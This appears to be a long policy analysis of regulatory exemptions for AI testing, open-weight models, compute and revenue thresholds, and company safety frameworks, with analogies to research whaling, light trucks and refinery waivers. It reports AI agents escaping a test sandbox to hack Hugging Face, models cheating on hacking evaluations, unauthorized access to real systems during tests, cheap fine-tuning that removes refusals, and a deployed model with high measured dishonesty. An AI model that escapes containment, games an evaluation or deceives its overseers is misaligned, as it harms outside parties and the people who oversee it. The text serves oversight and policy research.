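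Containment often works. In a separate analysis of its hacking tests, AISI found that every model tried to cheat some of the time, but AISI's secure infrastructure stopped an attempt that could otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorized access to real systems. A fourth turned up later in transcripts that the search had missed. This rate is low, but a single test run can harm an outsider, and developers run very many tests.

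### Company practice and legal exemptions

Neither event used a legal exemption. OpenAI and AISI each followed their own testing practice, and no AI law in force specifically required live monitoring of such a test. A company can therefore have a research exception in practice even if no legislator wrote one. OpenAI's published framework for legal compliance does little to change this, because OpenAI applies its risk process to models deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that come from models circumventing oversight.

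A bill in the US Congress would exempt testing from a new reporting requirement for AI developers. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, and cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. As *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports, the bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. They would also have to report certain grave events, such as $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only if these happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

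OpenAI's hacking test was structured testing, so the bill would apparently not require a report of a similar break-in even if it caused more than $100 million in damage. The draft dates from July 13, before anyone had publicly disclosed the incident, which may explain the wording. SB 53's exclusion for deception is narrower because it applies only in tests designed to provoke that deception. It would probably not cover a test of hacking against simulated targets, which is not designed to provoke deception of the developer's staff. Excluding behaviour that a test is designed to produce is much easier to defend than excluding anything that happens during a test.

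### Whaling for science

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling has a research exemption that an international court examined in detail. Article VIII allows a member government to give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers and on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". The article also requires permit holders to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so research whaling also produces meat for sale.

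The clause became far more valuable when a moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s. Japan began research whaling in the Antarctic in 1987 with a programme called JARPA, which killed about 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. Its successor, JARPA II, started in 2005 with yearly targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. It caught far fewer, taking 103 minke whales in the 2012–13 season and a total of 18 fin whales and no humpbacks over all its seasons.

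Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled on March 31, 2014. By twelve votes to four, the judges held that the permits for JARPA II fell outside Article VIII and ordered Japan to revoke them. The Court accepted that JARPA II could broadly count as scientific research and then asked whether the programme's "design and implementation are reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". The judges applied this as an objective standard, so Japan's own view of its programme did not settle the matter, and they did not need to decide what Japan's real motives were.

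The Court looked at the choice of lethal methods, the sample sizes, the gap between targets and catches, the timetable, the scientific output and the coordination with related research. Japan had not seriously studied whether it could make more use of non-lethal methods. It kept the same objectives as catches fell, which suggested that the original targets were larger than necessary for the research. JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales by then, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from it. Neither paper addressed the programme's objectives, and together they used data from nine whales. The Court did not object to the sale of meat in itself, but it noted that the scale of the killing could suggest a purpose other than science.

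The judgment ended one programme but did not change the exemption's wording. Japan cancelled its next Antarctic hunt, but in 2015 it started a new programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year and stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about research on marine life. It left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

### Applying the Court's test to AI

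The test suits AI because nobody has to prove that a company acted in bad faith. OpenAI described its July evaluations as a way to make its models safer, and they clearly were research. Whether their design and implementation were reasonable for measuring hacking ability depends on several details:

- *Method.* OpenAI had good reason to turn off the filters. The aim of the test did not require it to go without monitoring.
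- *Scale.* Some agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow, and no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Difficult tasks can reveal new abilities, but the people who made the test had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 tasks accounted for 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in.
- *Response to problems.* OpenAI resumed testing two days after it found that agents had taken over the package service.
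- *Output.* Agents were searching for the answers instead of solving the tasks. A score earned that way would not measure the ability that OpenAI was studying.

The design looks partly reasonable, but the implementation is much harder to defend, at least from July 7. AISI's test is easier to defend because open internet access served its stated aim, staff stopped the tests quickly and the institute published an account a week later. But the test lacked purpose-built monitoring, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going outside the task as the only way to succeed.

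AI-driven development is more like research whaling, because the exempt activity is itself commercially valuable. Suppose a company runs 200 copies of an internal model for a month to learn how well it finds errors in code. If 20,000 copies are correcting product code a year later, the research question no longer explains why there are so many. The company may still be learning something from them, as Japan did from the whales it caught, but most of the copies would not be running mainly for research.

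Judges could apply the reasonableness test to JARPA II because Japan had published a research plan with objectives, sample sizes and a timetable. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) of the EU AI Act require no research plan, notice or record of use. The ruling also came more than eight years after JARPA II began, whereas the agents needed only days to get from OpenAI's sandbox into Hugging Face. A reasonableness test applied afterwards could discourage bad programmes but would be too slow to stop a dangerous experiment.

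### The cost to safety research

Strict limits could hamper work that makes AI safer. If outside testers had to keep every filter on, they would underestimate what a model can do for someone who gets around the filters. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organization Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, but thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Testers might also disclose less if every surprising result brought a penalty.

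Tighter controls have already delayed research. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its frontier work, and many Astra workloads were still paused in mid-August. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which reduced but did not prevent the disruption to that work. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident and could not resume most evaluation activity until around October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For about two months, the UK government had less of the information these tests provide.

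AISI used the time to restrict internet access, add live monitoring and redesign its tests. Testers can take these steps and still measure what a model can do without its filters, so the objection is weaker against them than against a ban on such tests. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring" and that missing monitoring was the common failure in the recent incidents.

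Even so, a legal requirement might fix today's methods in place while models and tests keep changing. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risks now emerge during development itself, but AISI wants to help companies establish best practice and does not seek to mandate requirements. The burden would also fall unevenly. OpenAI can pay security staff to answer alerts at night, but a university group studying a small model on its own computers usually cannot. The group also has much less reason to, because a weak model with no internet access is unlikely to break into anything.

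## Open-weight models and developers below a size threshold

A weak model on a university's own computers needs little regulation, but "weak" is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers base exemptions on features that are easier to check. One EU exemption applies to many open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Other provisions exempt developers that used little computing power in training or that earn little revenue. None of these features measures danger directly, so each exemption works only to the extent that its chosen feature is linked to danger.

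### Open source in the EU AI Act

The Act treats open-source applications and open-source models differently. For applications, Article 2(12), as amended in 2026, excludes AI systems under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency rules for chatbots, deepfakes and similar uses. For example, the Act covers an open-source program that ranks job applicants but not one that sorts holiday photographs.

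The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for developers of general-purpose models. Article 53(2) exempts developers of open models from two of them, and Article 54(6) also exempts them from appointing a representative in the EU. Neither exemption applies to a model with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models.

| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
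|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | Yes |

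Closed models without systemic risk do not carry the last duty either, so the exemption really concerns only the first three rows.

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and economic growth, and that a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage has already been transparent. But the weights do not reveal what the developer trained the model on, so the copyright and training-content duties remain. Under the European Commission's *Recital 104*, openness is not "a sufficient reason" to excuse a model with systemic risk. That makes sense, because publishing a model lets others inspect it but does not test it for knowledge of weapons or make it safer.

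The transparency argument does not fit the technical documentation well. That documentation covers how the developer tested the model and what the results were, which nobody can learn from the weights. Outsiders can run their own tests, but they have to pay for them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

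Many models that people call open do not qualify for the exemption. The licence must generally let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include limiting use to research and requiring companies with very many users to get an extra licence, as Meta's Llama licences did above 700 million monthly users. A developer also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own paid platform, though it may sell optional support. The developer may verify users' identities and forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate.

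### Open release in state laws and company frameworks

SB 53 has no open-source exemption. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification" and "copying", so a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights must produce the same transparency report as one that sells access. But some duties mostly stop applying after an open release. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, large developers' frameworks have to cover the security of "unreleased" weights only. The EU Code of Practice also ends the duty to protect a model's weights once they are public. New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach to deployment.

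Company frameworks mostly apply the same danger thresholds to open and closed releases, but an open release calls for a different test. A company that sells access to a model can count its filters and monitoring as protection, but if it publishes the weights, it has to assume that somebody will remove those safeguards. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that this version did not reach the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised not to release any model it rated high-risk until it had reduced the risk.

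These promises bind only the companies that made them. Moonshot and Z.ai, the Chinese developers of two of the strongest open-weight models, are not among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared.

### Benefits and risks of open weights

Open weights let people build things that no company would sell them. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Open models also put pressure on prices. In September 2026, the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but these are fairly ordinary facts about the market. It also reports that policymakers in Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it.

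Another benefit of open weights is outside scrutiny, which safety research depends on heavily. Researchers without a contract with a large AI company can examine an open model's inner workings, retrain it and publish what goes wrong. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish retrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, which its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests, on a budget of under $200. The retrained model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests.

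That experiment also provides the main argument against a generous exemption. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, and filters that run on the developer's own servers don't come with the download. Once people have copied the model, the developer can't withdraw it. The Commission can order a recall of a general-purpose model from the market, but that wouldn't remove copies on private computers. The Act also requires developers to keep reducing systemic risks throughout a model's life, but they can't update the copies people already have, so almost all the useful work on an open model has to happen before release.

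In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's open model GLM 5.3 had produced working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that were in Firefox's published source code but had not yet been sent to users. The developer of a closed model could block such requests or close the accounts if it learned of them, but Z.ai cannot do this for people who run the model themselves.

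### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models are currently months behind closed ones, though the gap depends on the test. If they were years behind, society would have time to prepare for each dangerous ability before it became freely available.

- On general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.
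- On hacking, GLM-5.3 was the best open model and matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

The last result suggests that public benchmarks may overstate the ability of open models, possibly because developers can train models for questions they have seen. Even ten months is short compared with the time it takes to amend a law. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking at the start of September 2026. If the six-to-seven-month lag held, an open model would reach similar ability in March or April 2027. That is an extrapolation, and developers could still withhold such a model or weaken it before release.

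The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that Moonshot had tried to weaken the open-weight model's hacking ability by removing cyberattack material from its training data. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on November 4.

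Removing training material is a better safeguard for open weights than teaching a model to refuse, because a $200 retraining then has no hidden knowledge to unlock. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that small models trained without material on biological threats resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on it. Hacking is harder to filter out because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which probably explains why Kimi K3.1 Pro kept so much of its hacking ability. Still, Moonshot gave up some performance to reduce a risk that none of the exemptions above required it to address.

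### Thresholds of computing power and revenue

The EU's exemption for open models does not cover models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, as an indication that a model is general-purpose at all. It can also designate a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. But developers below 10^25 have no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission would have to notice such a model itself or hear of it from its scientific panel.

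A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. As companies build larger data centres, it catches more models that are nowhere near the frontier. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP and that the Commission had not committed to an update. A review of the threshold was on an internal list of priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), but the July 2026 text of the Act still had the old number. Better training methods also let developers build more capable models without reaching the threshold.

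SB 53 sets a computing threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue threshold of $500 million, which counts a developer and its affiliates together. Developers below the revenue threshold only have to include in their transparency reports the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. They do not have to report any assessment of catastrophic risk.

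The revenue threshold was initially $100 million. In *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase to $500 million among the changes that the bill's supporters made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes removed the planned audits, excluded models below the computing threshold and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The act's findings refer to burdens on smaller companies, but the $500 million figure was the result of bargaining. The committee's analysis gives no estimate of how many developers had revenues between the two amounts, or of how risky their models were.

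Revenue is a reasonable sign of whether a company can afford paperwork, but a poor sign of what its models can do. Amodei has put Anthropic's 2023 revenue at about $100 million, so the same test would have classed the company as small throughout 2024, when it was already one of the leading developers. A start-up can also raise billions before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion in April 2025 without a product.

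### A capable model below the line

The Assembly committee's analysis cites DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, as an example of a modern frontier model, but R1 did not meet the bill's definition of one.

The usual estimate of training computation multiplies six by the number of parameters and by the number of *tokens*, the word fragments a model learns from. R1's underlying model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

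6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Further training added comparatively little. The total is about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of California's threshold. R1 and its offshoots show three ways for a capable model to stay below a line, and who would be responsible under today's rules:

- *Efficient training.* DeepSeek would be the provider of R1, the Act's term for the responsible developer. As R1's weights are open, it would owe only the copyright policy and the training summary, unless the Commission designated the model. SB 53 would impose nothing.
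- *Distillation*, or training a smaller model on a larger one's output. DeepSeek had R1 write most of about 800,000 sample answers and trained smaller models on them. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 79.8% for R1. The company that distils a model is responsible for it, but the Commission's guidelines do not count the computation that went into training the parent. A parent at ten times the threshold could therefore have a capable offspring well below it.
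- *Modification of another firm's model.* DeepSeek did not build that 32-billion-parameter model from nothing. It started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which had taken about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only by using more than a third of the original computation. If the samples averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, it used less than a thousandth. Alibaba would remain the provider of the original, and DeepSeek would probably have no provider's duties for the new version, although it had supplied the new ability.

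The one-third limit is only indicative. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore still hold a modifier responsible after a small but dangerous change, though it would have to justify departing from its own numerical guide.

The limit produces odd results for the largest models. Suppose one company releases an open model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and another uses 5 × 10^24 to make it better at hacking. That is a sixth of the original, below the one-third limit, so the first company remains responsible for the model it released and the second normally takes on no duties. But if the second company cannot learn or estimate the original figure, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The same work then makes it the provider of a model with systemic risk, and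 it must notify the Commission. The Commission justifies the one-third limit partly by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of the model's safeguards when that takes little compute.

California's SB 53 is less clear about modified models. Its threshold of 10^26 operations includes later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". But it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and a company that modifies someone else's model has used only its own share. If one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model exceeds the threshold, but arguably neither firm is a frontier developer. The vetoed SB 1047 kept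 the original developer responsible for modified copies unless someone else spent at least $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations on further training. Many open-source developers objected to being responsible for what strangers did with their models, and SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 partly addressed distillation. It counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments moved the act's definitions towards California's.

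### Light trucks

Nobody has documented an AI developer changing its plans to stay under a threshold, but American carmakers changed theirs to get into a more lenient regulatory category.

When Congress ordered fuel-economy standards in 1975, it let regulators set separate ones for light trucks, which were then used mostly for work. From model year 1996 to 2004, each manufacturer's cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon and its light trucks only 20.7. A truck that just met its standard burned about a third more fuel per mile than a car that just met the car standard.

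Whether a vehicle counted as a truck depended on features such as ground clearance or a flat cargo floor, which manufacturers could design for. Chrysler gave its PT Cruiser, a compact family car, removable rear seats and a flat floor so that it counted as a truck and raised the average fuel economy of the company's truck fleet. Subaru increased the ground clearance of the 2005 Outback so that it would also count as a truck. Vehicles above 8,500 pounds when fully loaded, including the Hummer H2, were exempt from the standards until model year 2011.

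Light trucks grew from about a fifth of new vehicles in 1975 to about half in the early 2000s and more than 60% by the early 2020s. The lenient standard was only one cause. Petrol was cheap for much of that time, a 25% tariff protected American manufacturers from imported trucks, and many buyers preferred large vehicles. The evidence from Japan is clearer, because fuel-economy targets there became easier in steps as a car's weight rose. Ito and Sallee found that carmakers there produced an unusually large number of models just above the weights at which the target relaxed.

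### Small refineries

The American renewable fuel programme requires refiners to blend biofuel into petrol and diesel or buy credits from others who do. Congress exempted small refineries, those that process no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, until 2011. After that, a small refinery could ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for an extension each year if it faced "disproportionate economic hardship". This made the relief a derogation, and the number granted depended heavily on who was deciding. These are the EPA's initial decisions for each year's obligations:

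| Year | Exemptions granted | Biofuel obligation waived (million gallons) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8 | 190 |
| 2014 | 8 | 210 |
| 2015 | 7 | 290 |
| 2016 | 19 | 790 |
| 2017 | 35 | 1,820 |
| 2018 | 31 | 1,430 |

The waivers for 2017 came to more than 9% of that year's national requirement. They grew because a new administration applied the hardship test far more generously, not because refineries had shrunk. More refineries also applied once approval became likely, and petitions rose from 14 for 2015 to 37 for 2017. In 2022 the EPA denied every pending petition, but courts overturned most of those denials. In August 2025 the EPA decided 175 petitions, granting 63 full waivers and 77 half waivers.

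The size limit applied to each refinery regardless of its owner, so a Chevron plant in Utah could receive an exemption. SB 53 avoids this mistake by counting the revenue of affiliates, so a large company cannot get under the revenue threshold by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

### Staying small for ordinary reasons

Carmakers were already large when they chose which vehicle category to design for. Most small AI developers, by contrast, are small because they lack money, chips or customers, or because they serve a narrow market, so a cluster of them below a threshold is not evidence that they are staying small to avoid regulation. A company also seems unlikely to turn away sales to stay under SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, because the extra duties and possible penalties above it are trivial compared with the revenue it would give up.

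A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations could cut it to 9 × 10^24, just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, and lose very little performance. The duties above the threshold cost enough to give some developers a reason to do this. Companies building the most capable models would gain nothing, because they need far more computation anyway. The incentive is strongest for developers just behind them, many of which publish their weights. Regulators could check whether an unusual number of training runs fall just below the threshold, as Ito and Sallee did with Japanese cars, but many developers do not publish how much computation they use.

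The exempt share of risk can grow even when developers are not trying to avoid regulation. R1 fell below both thresholds because DeepSeek trained it efficiently, so a regulator that looked only for evasion would miss it.

The refinery case is closer to an EU procedure than to SB 53, whose threshold applies automatically and which gives no official the power to grant waivers. Under the EU procedure, a developer whose model passes 10^25 operations can argue that it does not present systemic risk, and the Commission decides case by case. The guidelines make this exception harder to widen than the hardship test. The developer has to supply the evidence, its duties continue while the Commission considers the request, and it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. It also cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk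 and not as proof that there is none.

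## When the company decides whether its own rule applies

Under that EU procedure, the developer argues for an exemption and the Commission decides. Company safety frameworks usually let the company do both. Some of the exceptions in these frameworks are not written as exceptions. If a rule applies to new models, for example, a company can avoid it by calling its product an update.

### Labels that work as exemptions

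- *Update.* SB 53 requires a transparency report whenever a developer deploys a "new or substantially modified" version of a frontier model, as the law firm O’Melveny summarizes it. The act does not define "substantially modified", so the developer makes the first decision.
- *Preview.* Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a safety report, explaining that the release was experimental. The report followed about three weeks later. SB 53 has no separate category for previews, so the same release would probably count as a deployment in California today.
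- *Coding tool.* A developer may argue that a limit written for general assistants does not suit a specialized model.

Companies are often honest when they call an update minor, and a company that fixes a small bug should not have to repeat weeks of testing. OpenAI tries to separate minor changes from major ones in its Preparedness Framework, which covers updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision.

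### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the warning levels on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests.

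A table in the Preparedness Framework lists the capability, risk and safeguards for each threshold. At High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and adds no further condition. The risk column describes how a model might get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

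In the system card, OpenAI called this wording "ambiguous". It had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and it did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safety of internal deployment. It therefore complied only if its reading of the table was correct.

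The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments and therefore violating SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that two other outside readers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, came to the same conclusion. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which is a party to the dispute.

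The text gives some support to both sides. A separate entry on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with that ability also reaches High in any category. If High cybersecurity capability alone were enough to require the report, this entry would add nothing for cybersecurity, though it would still matter for biology. But the framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to argue that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. The company's argument therefore already had a place in a safeguards report that the advisory group would review. On that reading, a lack of autonomy can satisfy the requirement but does not remove it.

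The ambiguity existed before OpenAI relied on it. In April 2025, the critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the safeguards "probably" applied at High cybersecurity. A footnote added that they might apply only with long-range autonomy, and that this was not clear. The critics' reading still fits the safeguards column better, and OpenAI had ten months to fix the wording before it relied on the looser reading. In February it promised to make its meaning explicit in a later version, but version 2 was still the current text in December.

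### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, the exception depended on something the company could not measure well. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the advisory group, had confirmed the result.

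The other evidence was mixed:

- GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, against 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours.
- Irregular, a security company, found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, it sometimes gave up or asked for hints, and the testers had to restart it.

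OpenAI treated the model as having High hacking ability because it could not rule that out. It also could not reliably measure long-range autonomy, but in that case it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. A consistently cautious approach would have required them until better tests existed.

This weakness dates from April 2025, when OpenAI moved long-range autonomy from its main list of tracked capabilities to a list for further research. OpenAI considered the threat too poorly understood to track in the same way as hacking, which may have been fair. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary from the time, objected strongly, arguing that autonomy was already emerging rapidly. Ten months later, however, a safeguard depended on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had decided to track less closely.

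### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July, the models that broke into Hugging Face worked without human direction for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that some critics went further and thought the models had reached the "Critical" level. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards.

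Johnston acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute. One route to Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was not clear that the flaws used in July qualified. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this. In September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently had not given that designation to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the break-in.

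In February, the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the state accuses the company of deceptive safety claims.

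The suit is about cybersecurity incidents, so it may never resolve what the disputed clause means. If a court takes up the February release, OpenAI's openness about how it read the clause could support a good-faith defence under SB 53 against a charge of making misleading statements. That defence does not cover failing to follow the framework.

### Google and Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models reason longer before answering. The updated version that Google released on February 12, 2026 scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and the foundation that runs the test verified the result. Gallagher compares this with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but that was the score without Deep Think. The earlier version of Deep Think scored 45.1%, so the score still nearly doubled on the fairer comparison.

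Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any for the new Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the release was safe.

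A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation and introduced it as the core intelligence behind that update. Gallagher infers that users had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The inference is plausible, but a company can build a new version from an old one and describe both as the same model without lying. Google has not publicly said exactly which version the update used.

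The name of the underlying model should not have mattered much anyway, because Google's own condition for new tests is an increase in performance. A near doubling of the score on a hard reasoning test looks material. If Google's additional evaluations were adequate and came before the launch, it may have kept its commitment to evaluate without publishing the results at the time. Otherwise it broke the commitment, and the public cannot tell which happened.

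The label also affects Google's duties under SB 53, which was in force by then. If the new Deep Think was a substantially modified model, Google had to publish a transparency report at launch, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk.

### xAI and Grok Code Fast 1

xAI's limit was much more precise. In August 2025 the company published a framework under which it would not deploy a model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on MASK. This benchmark first establishes what a model believes and then tests whether it contradicts that belief under pressure to lie. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, with a reported rate of 71.9%.

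xAI's answer was that the model was meant for coding, so the limit did not apply. There is something to this. MASK tests statements in conversation, and a high score might reveal little about how a model edits software. But a coding agent also reports to its user, for example on whether its changes passed a test, and a false report could do real damage. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control may even be greater with agents, since they act as well as talk.

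As Gallagher describes it, the limit covers any model. xAI could have written an exception or a separate test for coding models before the release, but it explained itself only afterwards. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%, just within the limit. Gallagher calls this figure an "honesty rate", but she must mean dishonesty for the comparison to make sense.

| Release | Commitment | Company's answer | Status |
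|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Misalignment safeguards at High cybersecurity | The safeguards also require long-range autonomy, which the model lacked | Reading of an unclear text; both the reading and the facts remain disputed |
| Updated Deep Think | New evaluations after a material increase in performance | Earlier evaluations applied, and Google also ran new ones | Disputed; a breach only if the new evaluations were late or inadequate |
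| Grok Code Fast 1 | No deployment above 50% dishonesty | The limit did not suit a coding model | Breach of a voluntary limit, on the reported figures |

SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, so the company could not have violated it. No public regulatory action over the Google or xAI release had surfaced by early December 2026.

### How much discretion the frameworks leave

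*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measures how far companies commit themselves in writing. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations and reasons, so a company can dispute it.

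Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 51%, so most could improve a lot by copying one another. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best practices combined would reach 75%. Governance includes who makes decisions and who checks them, which companies can settle without new science.

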